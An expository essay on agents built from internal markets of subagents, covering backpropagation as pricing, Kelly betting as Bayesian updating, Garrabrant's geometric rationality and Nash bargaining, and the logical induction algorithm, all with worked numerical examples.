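If the market's structure is settled and prices are stable, a subagent can calculate what to offer for its inputs. Suppose a delivery sells for 8 coins and an extra unit of charge allows half a delivery more. Charge is then worth 4 coins a unit. If a minute at the charging station yields three units, a minute is worth 12 coins, which is 8 × ½ × 3. In general:

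price offered for an input = sum over outputs of (extra output per unit of input × price of that output)

Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, multiplies rates of change in the same way. It starts from the error at the output and works back to find how much each earlier quantity contributed. John Wentworth compared backpropagation to markets in 2018, in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say that he covered only markets in which one trader follows another, and that they extend the result to wide markets.

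The parallel with backpropagation covers half of what happens in training. Backpropagation also finds how the error depends on each of the network's weights, and the training procedure then adjusts those weights. Market prices show what an input is worth to a subagent, but trading changes only the subagent's wealth, not how it turns inputs into outputs.

The limitation is clear in a theorem by the same authors. For any fully connected neural network of a common type, there is a deep market that performs the same calculation from input to output. The proof treats the numbers passing through the network as the state and gives each layer a subagent, whose action is to multiply the state by that layer's weights, add the layer's constants and set negative results to zero. It then assigns wealth only to the subagents whose weights match the network's.

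The proof starts from an already trained network. Each layer has only one subagent with money, so the auction has no competing bidders. In a real learning problem, the market would have to find that subagent by trying candidates and letting the bad ones lose money. A layer with ten inputs and ten outputs has 110 adjustable numbers. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10³³ candidates, whereas backpropagation computes how to improve all 110 numbers at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that blind enumeration is inefficient by comparison and that the market would need to store many more subagents than the network has parts. They suggest letting subagents learn their own weights by backpropagation, or using a market only when a change to the network's structure seems worthwhile.

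## Kelly bettors: when wealth is a Bayesian posterior and a bargain

An internal market can also settle beliefs through bets, as in the example of the crate in the corridor. How fast the market learns depends on how much each subagent stakes. Under one staking rule, Kelly betting, the subagents' shares of the total wealth are exactly the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to them.

### How much to stake

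Suppose a claim costs 0.5 coins and pays 1 coin if it rains tomorrow. A subagent with 100 coins correctly puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, and it gets the same offer every day. If it spends everything each time, its expected wealth after ten days is 619 coins, more than under any other rule. But it has money left only if it rains on all ten days, which happens about six times in a thousand. A fixed stake of one coin a day avoids that danger but keeps winnings from compounding.

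A Kelly bettor stakes the share of its wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of that wealth. Gains and losses multiply over repeated bets, and the logarithm turns this product of growth factors into a sum whose average is the long-run growth rate. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-run decision-making, John Kelly showed in 1956 that the rule maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's capital when the bettor has information of its own. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) state in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that, in the limit of many bets, a Kelly bettor ends up richer, with probability 1, than a bettor with the same beliefs and a different rule.

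To find the stake, let w be the subagent's wealth, p its probability of rain, m the price of a claim and q the number of claims it buys. It ends the day with w + (1 − m)q if it rains and w − mq if it doesn't. The expected logarithm is:

p × ln(w + (1 − m)q) + (1 − p) × ln(w − mq)

This is highest where its rate of change is zero, which gives:

q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

The claims cost mq, so the subagent spends a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth. In the example, that is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or a fifth. If p is below m, q is negative, and the subagent sells claims instead, risking a share (m − p)/m. Putting q back into the day's results gives two simple formulas:

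- wealth if it rains = w × p/m
- wealth if it stays dry = w × (1 − p)/(1 − m)

A subagent that gives zero probability to something that then happens loses everything.

### The price and the posterior

Now let two subagents trade with each other. Barometer puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and Almanac at 0.4, and each has 50 coins. The market clears when the claims that some subagents buy equal the claims that others sell, so all the q's must add up to zero. With wealth measured as a share of the total, this gives:

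price = sum over subagents of (wealth share × probability)

Here the price is half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4, which is 0.6. Barometer spends 25 coins on 41.7 claims. Almanac sells Barometer those claims and risks 16.7 coins of its own.

| | Barometer | Almanac | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coins before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Coins if it rains | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
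| Coins if it stays dry | 25 | 75 | 100 |

After rain, each subagent's new share of the wealth is its old share multiplied by the probability it gave to rain and divided by the price. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability it gave to the evidence and divides by the total probability of the evidence. A Bayesian who began with equal trust in Barometer and Almanac would also have forecast rain at 0.6, and after rain would trust them 2/3 and 1/3. Even if neither subagent changes its forecast, the shift in wealth raises the next day's price to 0.67, so the market as a whole learns from the rain.

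Beygelzimer and colleagues proved both identities for any number of bettors. They assume that an auctioneer matches the orders and takes no cut, that nobody tries to move the price, and that nobody revises a belief after seeing the price. The second assumption is implausible with only two selfish traders, since either could get a better price by trading less. The designer of an internal market can avoid this problem by writing the Kelly formula into the subagents, much as Holland fixed his rules' bids by formula.

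Subagents may also trade again before anyone knows the outcome. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) derives the market price for Kelly bettors who already hold claims. Its formula again amounts to an average of the bettors' forecasts, each weighted by the bettor's cash plus the value of its open bets at the new price. If a new weather report leads Almanac to raise its forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 after the first trade, the price rises from 0.6 to 0.757, and Barometer's share of the wealth rises to 57 per cent while the outcome is still unknown.

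### A bound on the market's errors

A forecaster's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it rains, a forecast of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a forecast of 0.2 costs 1.61. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that after any number of rounds, for every member of the market:

market's total loss ≤ member's total loss + ln(1 / member's starting share)

Each round multiplies a member's share by the ratio of its probability for the outcome to the market's. After many rounds, its share is therefore its starting share times e raised to the power (market's loss − member's loss). Since no share can exceed 1, taking logarithms proves the bound.

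In a market of 1,000 subagents with equal starting wealth, ln(1/share) is about 6.9. The market can trail its best member by at most this much in total, however many forecasts it makes. Adding another 1,000 hopeless forecasters with the same starting wealth raises the bound by only 0.7. The bound holds however the outcomes arise, even if an adversary chooses them, and members can change their forecasts from round to round in any way they like.

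However, the market can still get worse without violating the bound. If it rains on 60 per cent of days and neither subagent ever changes its forecast, the opening price of 0.6 is exactly right. But Almanac's forecast of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.754 a day, while Barometer's 0.8 has 0.778, so in the long run Almanac ends up with nearly all the wealth and the price settles near 0.4. A Bayesian who considered only these two hypotheses would make the same mistake. Adding a subagent that forecasts 0.6 fixes this, and the bound shows that a designer can add a great many subagents with little harm to the market's forecasts.

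### Simulations, and bettors who stake less

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The bettors bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price stayed very close to the share of rounds in which the event had occurred so far. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest bettors were then those with beliefs near two thirds. The spread of wealth across beliefs matched the curve that Bayes' rule gives for someone who starts with no opinion about the probability and sees those 15 results. The simulation confirms what the algebra already implied, but it doesn't test how real forecasters behave.

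Professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Bill Benter, who used Kelly staking on a large scale, did so because his estimates might be wrong, according to *KellyBench*, and he also limited his bets because they moved the odds. Beygelzimer and colleagues found an exact interpretation of this habit. Someone who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who believes:

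λ × own probability + (1 − λ) × market price

The fraction λ therefore measures how much a bettor trusts its own belief over the market's. The price becomes an average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth times λ, so a confident bettor influences the price more than an equally rich but less confident one.

If Barometer and Almanac both halve their stakes, the price is still 0.6, but rain moves their shares of the wealth only to 58 and 42 per cent. Wealth moves more slowly, so it stays more widely spread. In a simulated market where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. It closely followed a frequency weighted towards recent results, in which an outcome from 25 rounds ago counts about a third as much as the latest. Such a market is noisier when the world is stable. It could do better when the world changes,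 although the simulation didn't test that.

In theory, fully rational bettors should set λ to zero. If the price already reflects what everyone knows, an offer to trade is a sign that the other side knows something, so nobody bets. Deferring to the consensus often works in practice too. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants. But if every subagent defers to the price, the market contains no information. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that each bettor learn its own λ by treating itself and the market as two experts and shifting weight to whichever forecasts better. A bettor that starts with half its weight on each can lose at most half its wealth.

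### Possible selves as owners

The usual argument for Kelly betting depends on long sequences of bets. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) gives a different argument that applies even to a single bet. In his example, he has 100 dollars and a coin that he thinks has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and he can bet on either side at even odds. He treats his possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, as both having a stake in what he does now.

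To maximize his expected money, he should bet all 100 dollars on heads. The tails-self would then have nothing, because the more probable self has bet his share on heads too. Garrabrant proposes instead that each self owns money in proportion to its probability. The heads-self bets his 60 dollars on heads and the tails-self bets his 40 on tails. The 40 dollars on each side cancel, leaving a bet of 20 dollars on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

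This rule is useful to anyone who builds one agent out of several. Garrabrant adds a friend named Kelly, who also has 100 dollars but thinks heads has only a 10 per cent chance. A third bettor, Marge, has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. The coin lands heads, and all three bet again.

| Bettor | Dollars | Chance of heads | First bet | Dollars after heads | Second bet |
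|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | 100 | 60% | 20 on heads | 120 | 24 on heads |
| Kelly | 100 | 10% | 80 on tails | 20 | 16 on tails |
| These two together | 200 | 35% | 60 on tails | 140 | 8 on heads |
| Marge | 200 | 35% | 60 on tails | 140 | 8 on heads |

Garrabrant and Kelly keep their opinions, and only their wealth changes. Marge has no subagents and changes her mind by Bayes' rule. She now trusts Garrabrant over Kelly by six to one, which raises her probability of heads to 53 per cent. Her bets match the combined bets of the other two in both rounds, so an observer who saw only the bets couldn't tell whether they came from one Bayesian or from two bettors with fixed opinions.

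If everyone instead bet everything on the likelier side, Garrabrant's and Kelly's bets would cancel out, while Marge would put 200 dollars on tails. Under that rule, how the whole behaves depends on how its members are grouped. With Kelly betting, the grouping makes no difference, so a designer can put one market inside another without changing what the agent bets.

### The bargain

The picture of two owners no longer holds when the bookmaker takes a cut. Suppose a winning bet earns only 95 cents per dollar staked. If both selves bet their full shares, Garrabrant ends up with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails, but he is paying the bookmaker to take bets that partly cancel each other. A single bet of 17.89 dollars on heads, the Kelly stake at these odds, also leaves him with 117 dollars after heads, but 82.11 after tails. Both selves can agree to bet less, but they need a way to divide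 the savings.

For this Garrabrant uses Nash bargaining. Each party has a disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and the rule selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over those points. A party with more bargaining power has its gain raised to a higher power. In this case the parties are the two selves, the weights are their probabilities, and each self gets no money if they disagree. The rule therefore maximizes:

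(wealth after heads)^0.6 × (wealth after tails)^0.4

The logarithm of this product is 0.6 × ln(wealth after heads) + 0.4 × ln(wealth after tails), which is the expected logarithm of wealth. The bet that maximizes the product also maximizes its logarithm, so the bargain and the Kelly rule give the same bet at any odds.

A market of Kelly bettors is a bargain in the same sense. The four parties are Barometer-if-it-rains, Almanac-if-it-rains, Barometer-if-dry and Almanac-if-dry. Each party's weight is its subagent's wealth share times the probability that subagent gives to that weather, so the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, in that order. There are 100 coins to divide in either weather. The product is largest when they are divided in proportion to the weights, so Barometer and Almanac split them 2:1 if it rains and 1:3 if it stays dry. The market produced the same amounts.

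### What the equivalence needs

The agent as a whole acts as if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. Each self values money in proportion to the amount, and the logarithm comes from the product of their utilities. If each self valued money roughly logarithmically, the bargain would maximize the logarithm of a logarithm. Garrabrant considers this version but isn't sure he endorses it, partly because the bets would no longer add up across groups.

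The disagreement point matters just as much. If each self could insist on keeping the original 100 dollars, no bet at even odds would be acceptable to both, because one self gains only what the other loses. If each could insist on 50, the bargain would produce a bet of 10 dollars on heads, half the Kelly stake. Zero is a natural choice for money, but it doesn't follow from the facts about the coin.

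The odds matter only for the simpler story in which each self stakes everything it owns on its own world. That story gives the Kelly bet if one can take either side of every bet at the same fair price. Garrabrant thinks large markets come close to allowing this.

The bargaining parties must also be divided as finely as the outcomes. Marge is torn between two hypotheses, one giving heads 60 per cent and the other 10 per cent. If they bargained directly, and each cared about its own expected money, they would agree to put all 200 dollars on tails, whereas the Kelly bet is only 60 dollars. To get the Kelly bet, Marge has to split each hypothesis again, into a self who sees heads and a self who sees tails. Garrabrant does this by treating the state of the coin as part of a person's identity.

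Given these conditions, the price formula, the wealth update, the loss bound and the match between the two maximization rules are theorems. The theorems don't show that possible selves have property that a majority could seize. A tails-self can't refuse a deal, and he will never exist if the coin lands heads. The long-run argument for Kelly betting doesn't need possible selves as parties to a deal, but Garrabrant's argument needs a judgement about what is fair to them. Bayes' rule alone doesn't settle whether to bet Kelly, because a Bayesian who maximizes expected money updates beliefs the same way Marge does and still stakes everything.

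Garrabrant compares a half-Kelly bettor to two agents with half the wealth each. One bets on its own opinion, while the other keeps its money, as if it agreed with the market. If the betting half wins, a Bayesian would trust it more next time. The half-Kelly bettor instead splits the money equally again, which moves wealth from its own opinion to the market's. He thinks this can make sense for someone who doesn't fully trust their own updating.

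### Geometric rationality

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant develops these ideas into a wider programme. He uses the title as the name for a group of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of some natural feature of the world or of oneself. An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results. A geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. With a bet of 20 dollars on the 60 per cent coin, the ordinary expectation of wealth is 104 dollars and the geometric expectation is 102. If the bettor puts everything on heads, they are 120 and zero. Besides Kelly betting and Nash bargaining, the group includes Thompson sampling and, arguably, Bayesian updating.

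*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (MorgneticField, December 2025) rebuilds the programme step by step, with equations. It begins with agents that each maximize their own expected utility, combines them through weighted Nash bargaining, and derives the other techniques as special cases.

For Bayesian updating, the parties are possible worlds, each weighted by its prior probability, and each gains by receiving more probability. If a letter is in room A, B or C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and C is found empty, the bargain gives A 62.5 per cent and B 37.5 per cent, as Bayes' rule does. Assigning zero to room C would make every product zero, so Garrabrant requires the remaining rooms to have a total probability of at least b, and then lets b approach 1.

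Thompson sampling chooses among options while still learning about them, taking each option with the probability that it is the best. A robot that gives the left-hand corridor a 70 per cent chance of being faster takes it 70 per cent of the time. In MorgneticField's version, each corridor has an advocate that favors it, with weights of 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right. The bargain maximizes left^0.7 × right^0.3, where left and right are the probabilities of taking each corridor and sum to one. The solution is 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right.

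This derivation explains less than it seems to. When a fixed total is divided, a weighted product is always largest if the shares equal the weights, so the bargain only returns the weights it was given. The useful part of Thompson sampling is the 0.7, which comes from an ordinary probability calculation. The advocates also value being chosen rather than finding the faster route, and MorgneticField lists the reason for this as an open question. Kelly betting is closer to a real result, because the parties value money and the odds affect the answer.

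Many of the other open questions concern disagreement points, which are what the parties fall back on if they don't reach a bargain. Money can't fall below zero if nobody can borrow, but most goals have no such floor, so both parties can lose, and the product of two losses is positive. The bargain therefore has to exclude every option that leaves a party worse off than its fallback. With two parties, the fallback is what each can do alone, but if there are three, two of them may prefer to leave together, and nobody has said which fallback should count. MorgneticField assumes that one refusal ends all cooperation, and calls this a simplification.

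It also turns out that the grouping can matter after all. If teams B and C bargain as teams, each with its own fallback, the product is:

(B's score − B's fallback) × (C's score − C's fallback)

Multiplying this out gives extra terms in which one team's fallback multiplies the other's score, so the result can differ from a single bargain among all the members. These terms vanish only if the fallbacks are zero, as they are for Kelly bettors, whose fallback is having no money. For other goals, MorgneticField concludes that the programme's result depends on how the members are grouped, which Garrabrant seems to hope to avoid.

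Dividing everything in proportion can also prevent an agent from getting much done. Suppose ten equally weighted subagents each want a different good, and the agent can pursue only one at a time. They may agree to choose at random, giving each good a one-in-ten chance. Garrabrant proposes letting ordinary maximizers handle some decisions and bargaining only between them, and he warns against making those maximizers too small. MorgneticField would prefer a single rule at every level but hasn't found one that works. Agents that randomize for fairness also violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and MorgneticField leaves open how to make them consistent enough to avoid a sure loss.

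## Logical induction: beliefs about mathematics as market prices

Kelly bettors learn from outcomes they observe, such as rain. But a reasoner can have every relevant fact and still be uncertain. Suppose the delivery robot has an exact map of 40 offices and has to say whether any route through all of them is shorter than 500 metres. The answer follows logically from the map, but checking the routes one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Until someone finds a faster method, the robot needs to assign the answer a probability. This is logical uncertainty, while uncertainty about whether there is a crate in the corridor is empirical.

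Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the rule must then be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. One could apply the rule only after someone proves the implication, but B's probability would be unspecified until then.

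In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed taking the probabilities of mathematical sentences from the prices in a market where traders bet on them. They describe their results as extending the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied from a list of events to every sentence in a formal language. This raises two difficulties that bets on the weather don't have: the sentences are logically connected, and some will never be proved or disproved, so bets on them will never pay out.

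### Traders, plausible worlds and exploitation

Each day, the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and it buys and sells claims on the sentence at that price. A claim is worth one coin if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

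A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that uses the prices so far, including today's, to determine how much of each sentence to buy, with negative numbers for sales. For example, a strategy can compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. A trader is efficiently computable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

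Strategies must vary continuously with prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. This is necessary because sentences can refer to the market. One example is "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and a claim on it is underpriced. At 0.5 or above, the sentence is false and the claim is worthless. A trader that bought a claim below 0.5 and sold one otherwise would place an order at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must place no order at some price in between.

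To decide whether a trader is doing well, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in plausible worlds. A world marks every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. A plausible world may still be impossible in ways nobody has proved yet, so early on, the 87,653rd digit of π can be both a 6 and a 7 in some plausible worlds.

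A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, a trader buys one claim on it a day, and the sentence appears on the list of theorems on day 10. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader is down by up to 4.5 coins. From day 10 onward, it is true in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains half a coin a day forever.

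This way of valuing holdings also works for claims that never pay out. Suppose neither A nor B is provable, but "A or B" is. A trader buys ten claims on A at 0.2 and ten on B at 0.3, for 5 coins. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 10 coins. An ordinary prediction market doesn't value holdings this way, because it relies on someone to settle the bet. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* objects on related grounds to the view that logical induction is "just" a market, pointing out that it needs several additional constructions.

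The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor. The criterion weakens an older standard, under which a rational person's beliefs must not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing one logical fact the bettor doesn't, so only someone who knew all of logic could meet the older standard. The logical induction criterion allows any finite loss and applies only to bookmakers with limited computing time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the criterion a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.

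### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices that take their orders into account. It has four parts:

1. It goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders and admits one more each day.
2. It gives each trader a budget. If an order could leave the trader further down than its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down. Nobody knows beforehand how much a good trader will have to risk, so every trader takes part in many copies, with budgets of 1 coin, 2 coins, 3 coins and so on.
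3. It adds up all the orders, with smaller weights for later traders and larger budgets. The result is the order of a single combined trader.
4. It finds prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than a negligible amount.

All of this can happen before there are any prices, because a strategy is a formula and the algorithm can scale and add formulas.

To illustrate the last part with a single mathematical sentence, suppose that two traders' weighted orders are 0.5 × (0.8 − price) and 0.5 × (0.3 − price). The orders sum to zero at a price of 0.55, where the first trader buys an eighth of a claim and the second sells an eighth. If the combined order is still positive at a price of 1, the price stays at 1. The combined trader then can't gain, because it pays one coin for each claim and a claim is worth at most one coin.

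With many sentences, the combined trader's order for one can depend on the price of another, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. Suitable prices can be shown to exist using a rule that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it gains nothing in any world. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the list, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough. The required precision increases each day so that the combined trader's possible gains over all time add up to at most one coin.

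A short calculation proves that no trader can exploit this market. The copy of trader k with a budget of b coins gets weight 1/2^(k+b), so all the weighted copies together can lose at most 2 coins. Suppose trader k could exploit the market, gaining without limit while never being down more than a fixed amount. If a copy had a budget larger than that amount, its budget would never restrict its trades, so it would also gain without limit. Its gains would still be unlimited after weighting, and the other copies could offset at most 2 coins of them. The combined trader would therefore gain without limit, which is impossible because the prices limit its gains to one coin.

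### Distant digits of π

A trader has enough time on day n to calculate the nth digit of π, so a test of uncertainty needs digits much further out. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions of these digits with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write down. The sentence for day n is "the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7".

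Suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 0.15, and a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader that sells one claim on each of 1,000 sentences receives 150 coins and owes about 100. If the price is always 0.06 instead, a trader that buys the same claims pays 60 coins and collects about 100. Either profit can grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep either price.

To satisfy the continuity rule, the seller can sell nothing at 0.10, half a claim at 0.105 and a whole claim at 0.11 or above, and a buyer can increase its purchases in the same way as the price falls below 0.10. The traders must also limit their risk, so they can keep only a certain number of bets open and have to wait for the deductive process to settle some before placing more. The wait may be extremely long, but the criterion has no deadline.

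The price stays near 0.10 only if no trader can find a group of these positions where 7s are more or less common. If a trader could pick out, in polynomial time, a group where 20 per cent of the digits were 7s, it would buy there and drive those prices towards 0.20. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches the overall frequency if no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select a group with a different frequency. π's distant digits are only assumed to be random in this sense, though the assumption is widely shared. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of its sentence moves to 0 or 1.

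### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 requirements that people have proposed for good reasoning about logic. They designed the algorithm to meet two of them, that it be computable and hard to exploit, and then proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some property, some trader could exploit the market.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving below 0.4 and above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy a claim each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 0.2 coins per cycle and never holding more than one claim. The final prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The price of a theorem converges to 1 and that of a contradiction to 0. If A and B can't both be true, the price of "A or B" converges to the sum of the prices of A and B. Otherwise, a trader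 could buy the cheaper side, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference in every plausible world.

Logical induction gets prices right before proofs are available. Coherence in the limit alone isn't hard to achieve, since a method that gives every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proves it will also end up with every theorem at 1. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each run takes far longer than the last. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input. Yet the price on day n of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as n grows, perhaps centuries before the nth run would finish. If these prices kept falling below 0.99, a trader could repeatedly buy a claim, wait for the proof and collect the payout of 1.

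Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The market can also learn to price more than one sentence per day. A trader can write out the sentence for input n² in polynomial time, so the market eventually prices that one correctly by day n too.

The same holds for relationships between sentences. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about 1 long before anyone can tell which of them is true. If they added up to 1.1, a trader could sell a claim on each, pay out one coin and keep 0.1.

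Prices are also well calibrated. Among sentences priced near 0.8, about 80 per cent are true, provided that the percentage converges. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each group are either all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of π is even. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence beforehand. But whenever a huge group turns out true, most of the sentences priced at 0.5 so far will have been true, and the prices will look badly calibrated. For sequences like this, the general calibration theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

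A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends with a price strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose its price were falling to 0. A trader with one coin could spend half of it when the price dropped below 1/2, a quarter when it dropped below 1/4, and so on, getting at least one claim each time. It would collect an unlimited number of claims for one coin, and there would always be some plausible world in which they all paid.

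"Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a sentence of this kind, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, because Gödel showed that the system can't prove its own consistency. Although the price of this general statement never approaches 1, the price of the limited version "no proof shorter than f(n) characters leads to a contradiction" does, however fast f grows, as long as f is computable. One of the 17 requirements was that belief in a general statement should approach certainty as its instances are confirmed, but no computable method can meet this requirement and also be coherent in the limit.

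The market is a computation, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own future prices. A logical inductor's current price for a sentence comes to equal the price it currently expects to set later. If the price were 0.3 today and predictably 0.6 next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Garrabrant and colleagues call a stronger version of this property self-trust. If the inductor conditions today on the later price of a sentence being above 0.95, it gives that sentence a probability of about 0.95 or higher, even if the sentence's unconditional price today is low.

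Self-reference of this kind usually risks paradox, as with the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8". If traders were confident it was true, they would push the price above 0.8 and make it false. With one such sentence for each day, the price approaches 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can find a bias on either side.

### Every logical inductor as a market

Simulating traders is only one way to produce such prices. John Wentworth has argued for a converse, that for any logical inductor, however it works inside, some market of traders reproduces its prices. This market contains the efficiently computable traders, with their budgets, and one more trader whose order is always the opposite of the others' combined order at the inductor's prices. If the others would together buy three claims on a sentence, this trader sells three, so the orders cancel and the market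 clears at those prices.

So far the argument would work for any prices, including absurd ones. Budgets rule out prices that the other traders can exploit, because the extra trader loses whatever the others gain. If one of them exploits the prices, the extra trader eventually goes broke and can no longer balance their orders. If none of them can, each one's gains have an upper limit. When the other traders' budgets are small enough, their total gains are also finite, and the extra trader can cover them from a finite budget.

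The converse shows what all logical inductors have in common, but it explains less about how they work than it first appears, because the proof constructs the extra trader from the same prices that the market is supposed to explain. That trader may contain nearly all the knowledge in those prices, and the other traders may never make a successful trade.

### Which logic the market assumes

Plausible worlds obey the rules of classical logic from the first day. The prices of a sentence and its negation come to add up to 1 partly because the market's accounting already treats exactly one of them as true. The usual Dutch-book argument that the two should add up to 1 has the same weakness, since it works only if someone will certainly settle the bet.

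Abram Demski's *Market Logic II* tries to remove the assumption and see which logic the trades produce. The goods can be anything priced between 0 and 1, and their prices need not end at either value. Contracts between a trader and the market replace logical connectives. One good implies another if the market can always trade the first for the second without risk, because the second is never worth less. In the table, G costs 0.3 and H costs 0.6.

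| Contract | What it pays | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Not G | one coin minus G | 0.7 |
| G or H | whichever is worth more | 0.6 |
| G and H | whichever is worth less | 0.3 |
| G or H, second version | the value of both, up to one coin | 0.9 |
| G and H, second version | any amount by which their combined value exceeds one coin | 0 |

"Not G" is a short sale, in which the seller sets aside a coin as collateral and owes G. Selling "not G" short gives back G, so double negation cancels as it does in classical logic. But when G is worth 0.3, "G or not G" is worth only 0.7. It is never worth less than 0.5, and it is worth a full coin only if G is worth 0 or 1. The second version of "or" makes "G or not G" worth a full coin, but it also makes "G or G" worth 0.6, twice as much as G.

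Demski tentatively reads the result as a logic of vagueness. A sentence such as "the corridor is crowded" might keep a price of 0.3 however much anyone learns, because it is only partly true. If the deductive process will settle a sentence G, the holder of "G or not G" can wait until G's price reaches 0 or 1 and then collect the coin, so the classical law holds again. This suggests that a logical inductor's classical behaviour comes from its rules for settling and valuing claims rather than from trading as such. *Market Logic II* is an early sketch. Demski hadn't checked all the details, still wanted a general account of when the goods in a market come to behave classically, and acknowledged that keeping every price between 0 and 1 is an assumption.

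### What the guarantees leave out

The algorithm is far too slow to run. If the traders' orders on some day involve 20 sentences, and prices move in steps of 0.01, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices to search. To enforce the budgets, the algorithm must also value the traders' holdings under every plausible way of making the sentences true or false, and there can be a million of these. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and the required precision rises every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

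The theorems also don't establish when the prices will become good. One could set every price to 0 for the first billion days and still meet the criterion for a logical inductor, provided that the later prices were sound. The budget argument does give a bound for the algorithm, but a very weak one. With the weights used above, the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of one coin, can gain at most 3 × 2²¹ coins, or about 6.3 million. The market could therefore make millions of one-coin mistakes that this trader could detect. A trader that reinvests its winnings would reach the limit after 23 doublings, but each doubling has to wait for proofs.

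Most traders are also much further down the list. There are about 10³⁰ different programs of 100 bits, and the algorithm admits one trader a day. In the market of Kelly bettors, a designer can start with a few hundred promising forecasters. A logical inductor is general because it doesn't rely on anyone picking out promising programs in advance, but this also makes it slower.

The theory has been more useful as a definition of good beliefs about logic. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an example from game theory. Two programs that can read each other's source code play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If FairBot has to stop searching after a fixed number of steps, it has either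 a proof or nothing. Levine suggests using logical induction to describe precisely how confident a program could be in its opponent while it is still searching.

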